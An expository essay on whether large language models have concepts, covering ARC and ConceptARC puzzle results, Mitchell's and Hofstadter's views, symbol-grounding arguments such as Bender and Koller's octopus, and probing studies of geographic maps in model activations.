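In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet published a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A rule might be to fill every closed shape with red.

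A high score on a mixed set of puzzles doesn't show which concepts the solver has. Arseny Moskvichev, Victor Odouard and Mitchell therefore made ConceptARC in 2023, with 16 groups of ten puzzles, each group built around one concept, such as inside and outside. A program with a 90% chance of solving each puzzle by a trick specific to that puzzle would solve all ten in a group only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If success depends on grasping "inside", a solver should get nearly all or nearly none of the group right. People solved 91% of the puzzles, and GPT-4 solved about a third.

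Scores then rose quickly. In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% on ARC, using a lot of computing power. Chollet and others released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025, and by December of that year OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could solve more than half of its tasks. OpenAI has released several stronger models since.

In 2025 Claas Beger, Mitchell and colleagues responded by testing how models were solving the puzzles. They gave ConceptARC to o3 and other models and asked them to state the rule as well as produce the answer. When the grids were given as text, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did. For example, the text represents each colour as a number, so a model can find a rule about the numbers that happens to give the right answer. When the grids were given as images, accuracy dropped sharply,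 but many of the stated rules were right, although the models often couldn't apply them.

So judging the models by accuracy alone overrated them on text and underrated them on images. The rules they stated are better evidence, although not conclusive, since a model's explanation may not describe what it did. An unintended rule isn't necessarily a bad one either. If it fits every example, the remaining objection is that people would find it unnatural. That is a fair objection to the claim that models share our concepts, but it matters less to whether they have concepts at all.

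### Mitchell's position in 2026

Mitchell does not deny that machines could have minds. Her doubts are about current ones. In an interview with Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she said that coping with novelty takes something like a collection of world models, that analogy is very much part of this, and that she doesn't think LLMs "yet have that kind of capacity". She is agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that AI is an "alien intelligence" with non-human ways of working, and that researchers lack good methods for measuring it. She wants them to borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, and she warns of the horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. (It was picking up unintended cues from the people around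 it.)

She gave more of her reasons in a 2025 TLS review of a book by the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield. One is that people readily attribute understanding to anything that writes fluently, as they did with the crude chatbot Eliza in the 1960s. She also considers the view that LLMs are "cultural technologies", more like a library than a person, and observes that nobody says the Library of Congress understands its books. But she accepts that LLMs have captured some of the meaning of language from how words occur together.

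Summerfield holds that we should say a system thinks if it behaves as though it does, unless there is a good reason not to. Mitchell is right that this is too hasty, because people are easily fooled. But if researchers lack good methods for measuring these systems, they also lack good grounds for saying that the systems can't make analogies. An intelligence could also work in an alien way and still make analogies, just as ACME and Copycat worked differently but often gave the same answers.

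The comparison with a library has also become less apt. A library can't apply a method to a problem that none of its books discusses, even if it contains every method the proof needs, but OpenAI's model used Roman Sauer's trick on two unrelated problems. Seeing that a trick from one field will work in another requires recognising what the two have in common, which is what Hofstadter means by analogy. Mitchell's interview with Riley took place in March, before those results, so her "yet" may be out of date, at least for mathematics. The results don't settle whether models cope as well with novelty in everyday life, because a proof checker can reject a bad analogy in mathematics but ordinary conversation has no comparable check.

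### Whether solving the puzzles would satisfy Hofstadter

A model that solved every altered puzzle by testing thousands of rules probably wouldn't satisfy Douglas Hofstadter, because it wouldn't help explain how people think. His group says that it builds programs to understand human minds, not to make computers "smarter". It is delighted when its programs make silly mistakes, and hopes that one day they might recognise how pathetic their efforts are and laugh.

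Answering wyz correctly would now be especially weak evidence that a model has concepts, because Mitchell and others have been explaining that answer in print for decades. A better test would give the model a new puzzle with several defensible answers, ask it to rank them, and check whether it preferred the deeper answer for a reason that would apply to other puzzles. Copycat's temperature provides a simple version of this ranking. Accuracy scores credit one answer per problem, so they don't measure whether a model prefers deeper answers or why.

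Hofstadter's standard is partly fair. People constantly stretch their concepts, so a system that could apply "shadow" only to patches of missing light would have at best a poor version of the concept. It is much less fair to insist that a machine stretch concepts the way Hofstadter thinks people do, through many small competing processes. That is a theory about brains, and people would still have concepts if it turned out to be false.

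His theory also says that each new analogy permanently broadens the concept. GPT-3 doesn't meet this condition, since it retained nothing of the general's story once the story left the prompt. Later models with fixed weights have the same limitation unless someone trains them further or gives them a memory. But a man who can no longer form lasting memories because of severe amnesia can still understand what a snow shadow is when somebody mentions one. So having concepts doesn't require lasting change, though acquiring them may.

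*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark for analogical reasoning, includes a solver modelled on Hofstadter's Copycat, with an LLM's prior knowledge in place of the Slipnet. The LLM proposes concepts that suit the puzzle, programs test them, and the LLM uses the results to make new proposals. This suggests that LLMs can supply related concepts on demand, whereas Copycat's designers had to enter them one at a time. It doesn't show that an LLM contains a Slipnet, and the paper describes the solver's resemblance to Copycat as loose and high-level.

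Hofstadter's theory of concepts is hard to reconcile with his verdict on GPT-3. If concepts are blurry, come in all sizes and can begin with the memory of one event, then having them is a matter of degree, and "no concepts" is a very strong claim about a system that could draw an analogy between the order of the alphabet and the order of temperatures. He could reply that GPT-3 had only read descriptions of events and never experienced one. But he also writes that someone who reads about one group violently expelling another may think "ethnic cleansing", even though the phrase appears nowhere in the article. On his account, it matters which concepts the story activates, not whether it arrives through the eyes, the ears or the fingertips.

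## Whether concepts learned from text refer to the world

Someone who reads a news report and thinks "ethnic cleansing" has experience of people and homes, which a model trained only on text lacks. The model could have a single internal state for coconuts, use it in every answer about coconuts, and apply it to a coconut-shaped building, but that state might still refer to the word rather than the fruit.

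Someone who tried to learn Chinese using only a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese would never find out what any of the words stand for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this kind of difficulty the symbol grounding problem. Millière and Buckner point out that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

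### The octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is brilliant at statistics, and it learns to predict the second islander's replies to the first. One day it cuts the cable and sends the first islander its own replies.

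Small talk goes well. Then the first islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how it went. The octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because such messages have had that answer before, but it can't build the catapult, since it doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is. Finally a bear attacks the islander, who has only a couple of sticks and asks for help, and the octopus has nothing useful to suggest. (Bender and Koller put the bear problem to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!")

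Their argument has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model trains only on expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information to learn the relation.

They conclude that such a model can't learn meaning. They use "something outside language" mostly to mean what a speaker intends to communicate. Meaning is then a set of pairs (e, i), each joining an expression e to an intention i, and understanding somebody means working out i from e.

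The bear example no longer works well as a test, since any current chatbot can give sensible advice about bears. That doesn't refute the argument, because most chatbots have had training beyond predicting text, and Bender and Koller exempt systems whose training data includes more than bare expressions. Also, an octopus that gave excellent advice about coconuts might still be unable to pick one out of a pile of fruit.

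The third premise is more doubtful than it looks. Suppose a text contains only the statement that left is the opposite of right. The statement would stay true if the two words were swapped, so nobody could learn from it which direction is which. But a large collection of text also includes the facts that most people write with their right hand and that British drivers keep to the left. A reader who knew these facts and could watch people write could work out which direction is left, and so which side of the road the British drive on. The more text there is, the fewer ways there are to match its words to things that make most of its statements true. A reader of enough text may therefore lack only a few connections to the world, rather than all meaning.

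### Meaning from a concept's role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the first premise because, they say, Bender and Koller assume that reference is the key to meaning but don't show it. "Justice" and "wit" are meaningful, though nobody can point to what they refer to. Even with a concrete term like "postage stamp", nobody could have considered everything it might apply to. A country could make stamps out of clear glass, make them too small to see, or give them wings that flew the letter to its destination. We would still call them stamps, because people would buy them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. On this view, the concept gets its meaning from its relations to payment, letters and delivery, and a model can learn those relations from text.

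They also explain why text would contain such relations. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so their writing carries information about those concepts, much as the moon's movements carry information about gravity. If meaning lies in how internal states relate to each other, researchers can tell whether a model has it only by examining those states.

The examples show that some concepts don't need a referent, but not that the concept of a coconut can do without one. The example of winged stamps shows that we can't list in advance everything a term refers to, but the term can still refer to things.

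A thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam also poses a problem for the view. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its rivers is another chemical, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone discovers chemistry, people on both planets draw the same inferences about what they call "water", yet they are talking about different liquids. A concept's role in inference therefore doesn't always determine what the concept refers to.

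Piantadosi and Hill can accept much of this, because they treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some concepts and not for others. They grant that the octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what a coconut looks like. People who didn't know that water was H₂O also lacked part of the concept of water, but they still had a concept of it. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), by contrast, argues that even theories that base meaning on inference need some contact with the world, such as somebody pointing and saying "this is a cat".

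That seems right for cats and coconuts, so Piantadosi and Hill's argument supports a weaker conclusion than their paper's title suggests, which is that a text-only model could have rich but incomplete concepts of such things. This would still contradict the claim that it has no concepts.

### Inheriting reference from other people

The second premise, that a model trains only on expressions, is also open to challenge. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". At the same moment, Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since the proof was Gödel's.

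Luke has never met Peano, and his only information about him comes from one mistaken sentence. When Luke uses the name "Peano", it still refers to Peano, as in Kripke's story about Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen, following Kripke and Putnam, say the name is connected to Peano by its history, which runs back through other people's use of it to Peano himself. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they leave it to experts to say which trees are elms.

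A model trained on the sentence Luke read has had about as much contact with Peano as Luke has. The words in its training data have a history, which can determine what they refer to even if the model has no way of learning that history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore ask whether the model belongs to the community that uses the word. They don't claim to settle this, but they think it's the right question. They imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen, and who gradually learns to write messages like "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that Izzy's words refer to things despite his isolation.

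Izzy may differ from a model in having intentions. Kripke held that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from, and *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses this condition against Mandelkern and Linzen. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the objection, and reply that a small child uses names successfully with at most an implicit intention of this sort, so it would be unfair to demand more of a model. Other philosophers weaken the condition or drop it. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, since developers build the model to continue the patterns of use in its training data, and Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can be enough.

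If mechanical repetition is enough for reference, a photocopy of a page about Peano refers to Peano too. It surely does, but nobody would say the photocopier has a concept of Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue only that a model's *words* may refer, and leave open whether the model itself does. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) likewise says that an inherited history explains how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but that this explanation is incomplete.

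To have a concept of Peano, a model needs both an internal state that functions as a concept and something that makes that state about Peano. Claude 3 Sonnet seems to have a state that functions this way for the Golden Gate Bridge. The history of the words associated with such a state could determine what it is about.

Models can also name new things, which a photocopier can't. A chatbot can draw a picture out of punctuation marks and name one of its parts, even though it has no earlier use of that name to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this problem in 2024, suggest that models may have the intentions needed to introduce a name, if crediting them with attitudes best explains their behaviour.

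### What a system is for

The philosopher Patrick Butlin accepts that machines can borrow concepts from the people they talk to, but, as Mandelkern and Linzen note, he thinks this works for chatbots and not for bare language models. He argues that what a system represents depends on what it needs information about to do its job. A medical chatbot's job is to diagnose users and recommend treatment, which it will do badly unless it tracks whether the user really has a rash. GPT-3's job was to continue text, which required only information about which words are likely to follow others. So a state connected with the word "rash" could be about rashes in the chatbot, but in GPT-3 it would be about the word.

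A chatbot that represents rashes can rely on users and doctors for the rest of the concept, as most of us rely on experts for the concept of an elm. Butlin doesn't think the chatbot needs to have had a rash, or even a headache, to share our concepts of them.

GPT-3 could answer many trivia questions correctly, which seems to require representing facts about the world. Butlin replies that GPT-3 might only represent that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. People may use GPT-3 to settle a quiz, but this doesn't give it a new function in the sense that matters for representation, just as using a screwdriver to open paint tins doesn't give the screwdriver a new function.

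If Butlin is right, Hofstadter's verdict on GPT-3 was correct for concepts of concrete things, but not because GPT-3 gave silly answers about bridges, and the verdict wouldn't apply to ChatGPT. But Butlin moves too quickly from the job of the whole system to what its parts represent. Othello-GPT's job was to predict the next move in a list, and it did this with states that tracked the discs on a board. An explanation of its success that didn't mention the discs would leave out how it worked. Tracking rashes could likewise help a model predict what people write about rashes.

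Butlin's view also implies that a fairly short round of extra training could turn a model's states about words into states about rashes while hardly changing the states themselves. Philosophers who think a state's content depends on its history can accept this. But then "GPT-3 had no concept of a rash" could be true, and we would learn very little from it about GPT-3's internal workings.

### Colours, directions and maps

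If a model tracks the world in order to predict text, its internal states might be arranged somewhat like things in the world. To test this for colour, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), compared models' activations for colour words with CIELAB, a coordinate system where the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest, but closer than chance would explain.

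Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested whether a model could connect such a structure to something new in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*. They showed GPT-2 and GPT-3 a few examples of what "left" means in a small grid, then asked about related words such as "right". The smaller models struggled, but the largest could often apply words it had not been taught. This would be expected if the model had already learned from text how directions are related and needed only a few examples to match the words to directions in the grid. However, the grid was itself made of text. The experiment shows that the model could match one structure to another, but does not establish whether "left" had referred to anything beforehand.

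The best-known evidence is a map. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Meta's Llama 2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to read each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the probes on places left out of the training by

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average),

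so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The largest model scored 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for the United States, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Similar probes for the year in which a historical figure died scored 0.84.

Gurnee and Tegmark saw a problem with this themselves. A model might represent only which country each place is in, and have no idea where the countries are. The probe could then learn a latitude for each country and compute

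latitude = (latitude of France × "in France") + (latitude of Japan × "in Japan") + …,

where each label in quotation marks is 1 or 0. The map would look quite good, but the geography would all be in the probe. To check, they trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. On a measure of error where 0.5 is chance, the average for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put a missing country in roughly the right direction but in the wrong place. They call this weak evidence that the model has a geography of its own and the probe merely converts it into our coordinates.

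### A map of the world or a map of the text

The names of nearby places tend to appear near similar words in text, so a map might come from these patterns. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how far this explanation holds by running the same kind of probe on static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, computed from the words that tend to appear near it. For each place, he averaged the vectors of the words in its name, without processing the name through a network.

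He also used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, each of which represents a particular place instead of every place with the same name. The table gives the results for about 6,000 test places with an article vector. The third column is the correlation between predicted and true positions within a country, where 0 means the predictions are unrelated to how far north or east a place is.

| What the probe reads | R² (latitude / longitude) | Correlation within countries | Typical error |
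|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Activations of Llama 2 7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The averaged word vectors get about halfway to a perfect score. They partly reflect local habits of writing. For example, the names of eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and the names of western places are closer to American universities. Llama 2 does much better, but Barenholtz finds that most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Guessing the average position of the correct country scores at least 0.96, which beats Llama 2. When he left a continent out of the probe's training, every method did worse on that continent than guessing the average position.

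So a high score is poor evidence of a map, but one of Barenholtz's own tests suggests that Llama 2's activations encode more than a place's country. He removed from the activations everything that the country could predict and trained a new probe on the rest. The correlation within countries was then about 0.55 for latitude, and it fell only to 0.46 when he also removed what static vectors could predict. The activations therefore contain real geographical detail, most of which is not in simple averages of word vectors, though richer associations between words might account for it.

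*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reaches a similarly mixed conclusion by a different method. Spelling alone accounts for half to two thirds of Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for the world and the United States. But the probes recover 63–77% of what spelling leaves unexplained, so most of the remainder comes from something more than the names. For New York City, the scores could reflect either a map of the city or clues in the names.

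Text reflects the world, which weakens the objection that language models only mirror text. Somebody who has read that Lyon is on the way from Paris to Marseille has learned some geography from words. The objection still has some force, though. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research that recovered the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. A model trained on enough Tolkien would presumably contain a decent map of Mordor, so having a map can't be enough to refer to a real place.

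### Whether a match in structure fixes what a state is about

The philosopher Iwan Williams takes up this problem. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from a precise notion of a match. Internal states match a set of things if there is a way of pairing them up such that

a is related to b inside the model exactly when f(a) is related to f(b) in the world,

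where f(a) is the thing paired with a. For cities, closeness between activations might correspond to closeness on the ground.

Matches of this kind are too easy to find. Any five states that differ in strength match any five people who differ in height, if we pair the strongest state with the tallest person and so on down. Williams therefore requires the system to *use* the match, meaning that the relations between the states must affect what the system does, and its success must depend on how well they match the thing in question. Distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but this would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

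Some evidence suggests that relations between a model's internal states affect its answers. Williams describes an experiment by Jack Merullo and colleagues in which a model turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" by adding a vector to its activations. Adding the same vector while the model was processing "China" pushed it towards "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases, so it can't be the whole mechanism.

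Success is harder to assess because it depends on the model's task. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would fail at naming the capital but succeed at predicting what people write. Williams thinks training determines which task the model has. Training on text prediction rewards the likely word, whether or not it is true. Human feedback can reward an answer for being true, so a model trained that way has a task that concerns Poland itself. This resembles Butlin's distinction, but Williams allows that even a model trained only to predict text might use a match with the real world to do so.

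The two kinds of training differ less sharply than this suggests. A rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward the wrong answer, so human feedback ties a model to the facts only as far as the raters know or check them.

Williams also proposes an experiment using countries and their capitals. Writers often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, although the capitals are Canberra and Abuja. Researchers could shift a model's activations towards either the true pattern of countries and capitals or the pattern of which names occur together, and see which change helps the model more at its task. If the true pattern helped more, the model would be relying on a match with the world.

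Nobody seems to have tested directly whether models' internal maps and timelines are about the world or about the statistics of text. In 2023 Yida Chen and colleagues shifted models' activations for a city away from its true coordinates, and the models got worse at saying which country it was in. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama 2 that, when set to different values, changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Both results suggest that models use their maps and timelines, but neither experiment compares the world with the statistics of text, so they can't settle the question.

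### What images and action change

Bender and Koller imagine giving a text-trained model a huge pile of photographs with nothing to connect them to the text, and then asking which part of a photo shows something cute. They think it would be absurd to expect an answer. But they accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs with captions, because each caption pairs words with what they describe.

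A model trained on captioned pictures can pick out a coconut, which the octopus couldn't. Such a model also provides better evidence about what its states track, because a state that responds to photographs, as Claude's bridge feature does, can't depend only on which words appear together.

A system that acts can find out that it was wrong. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot from 2022 that used a language model to plan. When someone says they have spilled a drink, it plans steps such as finding a sponge and wiping up the spill, then carries them out. If there is no sponge where it looks, the plan fails, however plausible it was. Software can get similar feedback without a body. Bender and Koller argued that a model trained only on the text of computer programs couldn't learn what the programs do, but developers now also train models by running the code the models write and rewarding them when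 it passes tests. For programming languages, this supplies much of what Bender and Koller said was missing.

Hofstadter also put his hopes in sight, hearing and action, but Millière and Buckner describe an argument that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world, because representation depends on whether training selected internal states for that purpose. Images and bodies are surely not sufficient, since a picture reaches a model as a list of numbers, just as text does, and a badly trained model might learn only which patches of colour go with which captions. The claim that they are unnecessary is more controversial, and the nearest thing to a test comes from people who have never had one of the senses.

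### Colour without sight

The philosopher John Locke thought that somebody born blind could learn facts about colours, such as that marigolds are yellow, but would not understand colour. A 2021 study of blind and sighted adults by Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found almost the reverse. The blind participants were less likely than the sighted participants to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but they reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a colour than two cars were, and they gave similar explanations. They could also extend this reasoning to objects the researchers had made up.

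So people can acquire a working theory of a property they have never perceived, and they must have learned much of it from other people's talk. This is good evidence against the idea that each concept needs its own sensory experience. It also suggests a better test for language models, which is to ask whether two examples of an invented gadget are likely to be the same colour, and why. Asking what colour a banana is would reveal less, because a system could absorb that fact from text without understanding colour.

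The comparison between people born blind and a model trained only on text has limits. People born blind have handled bananas and ridden in cars. They learned to talk with people who were attending to the same things, and they can connect "red" to objects they know by touch. Their case shows that people can have a few concepts without the usual sense when many of their other concepts are already tied to the world, but it can't show that a whole system of concepts could work without such ties.

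Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing before she was two and later wrote several books, but even her case doesn't show that language alone can teach someone what words refer to. By her own account, she first grasped that things have names when her teacher held one of her hands under a running pump and spelled "water" into the other.
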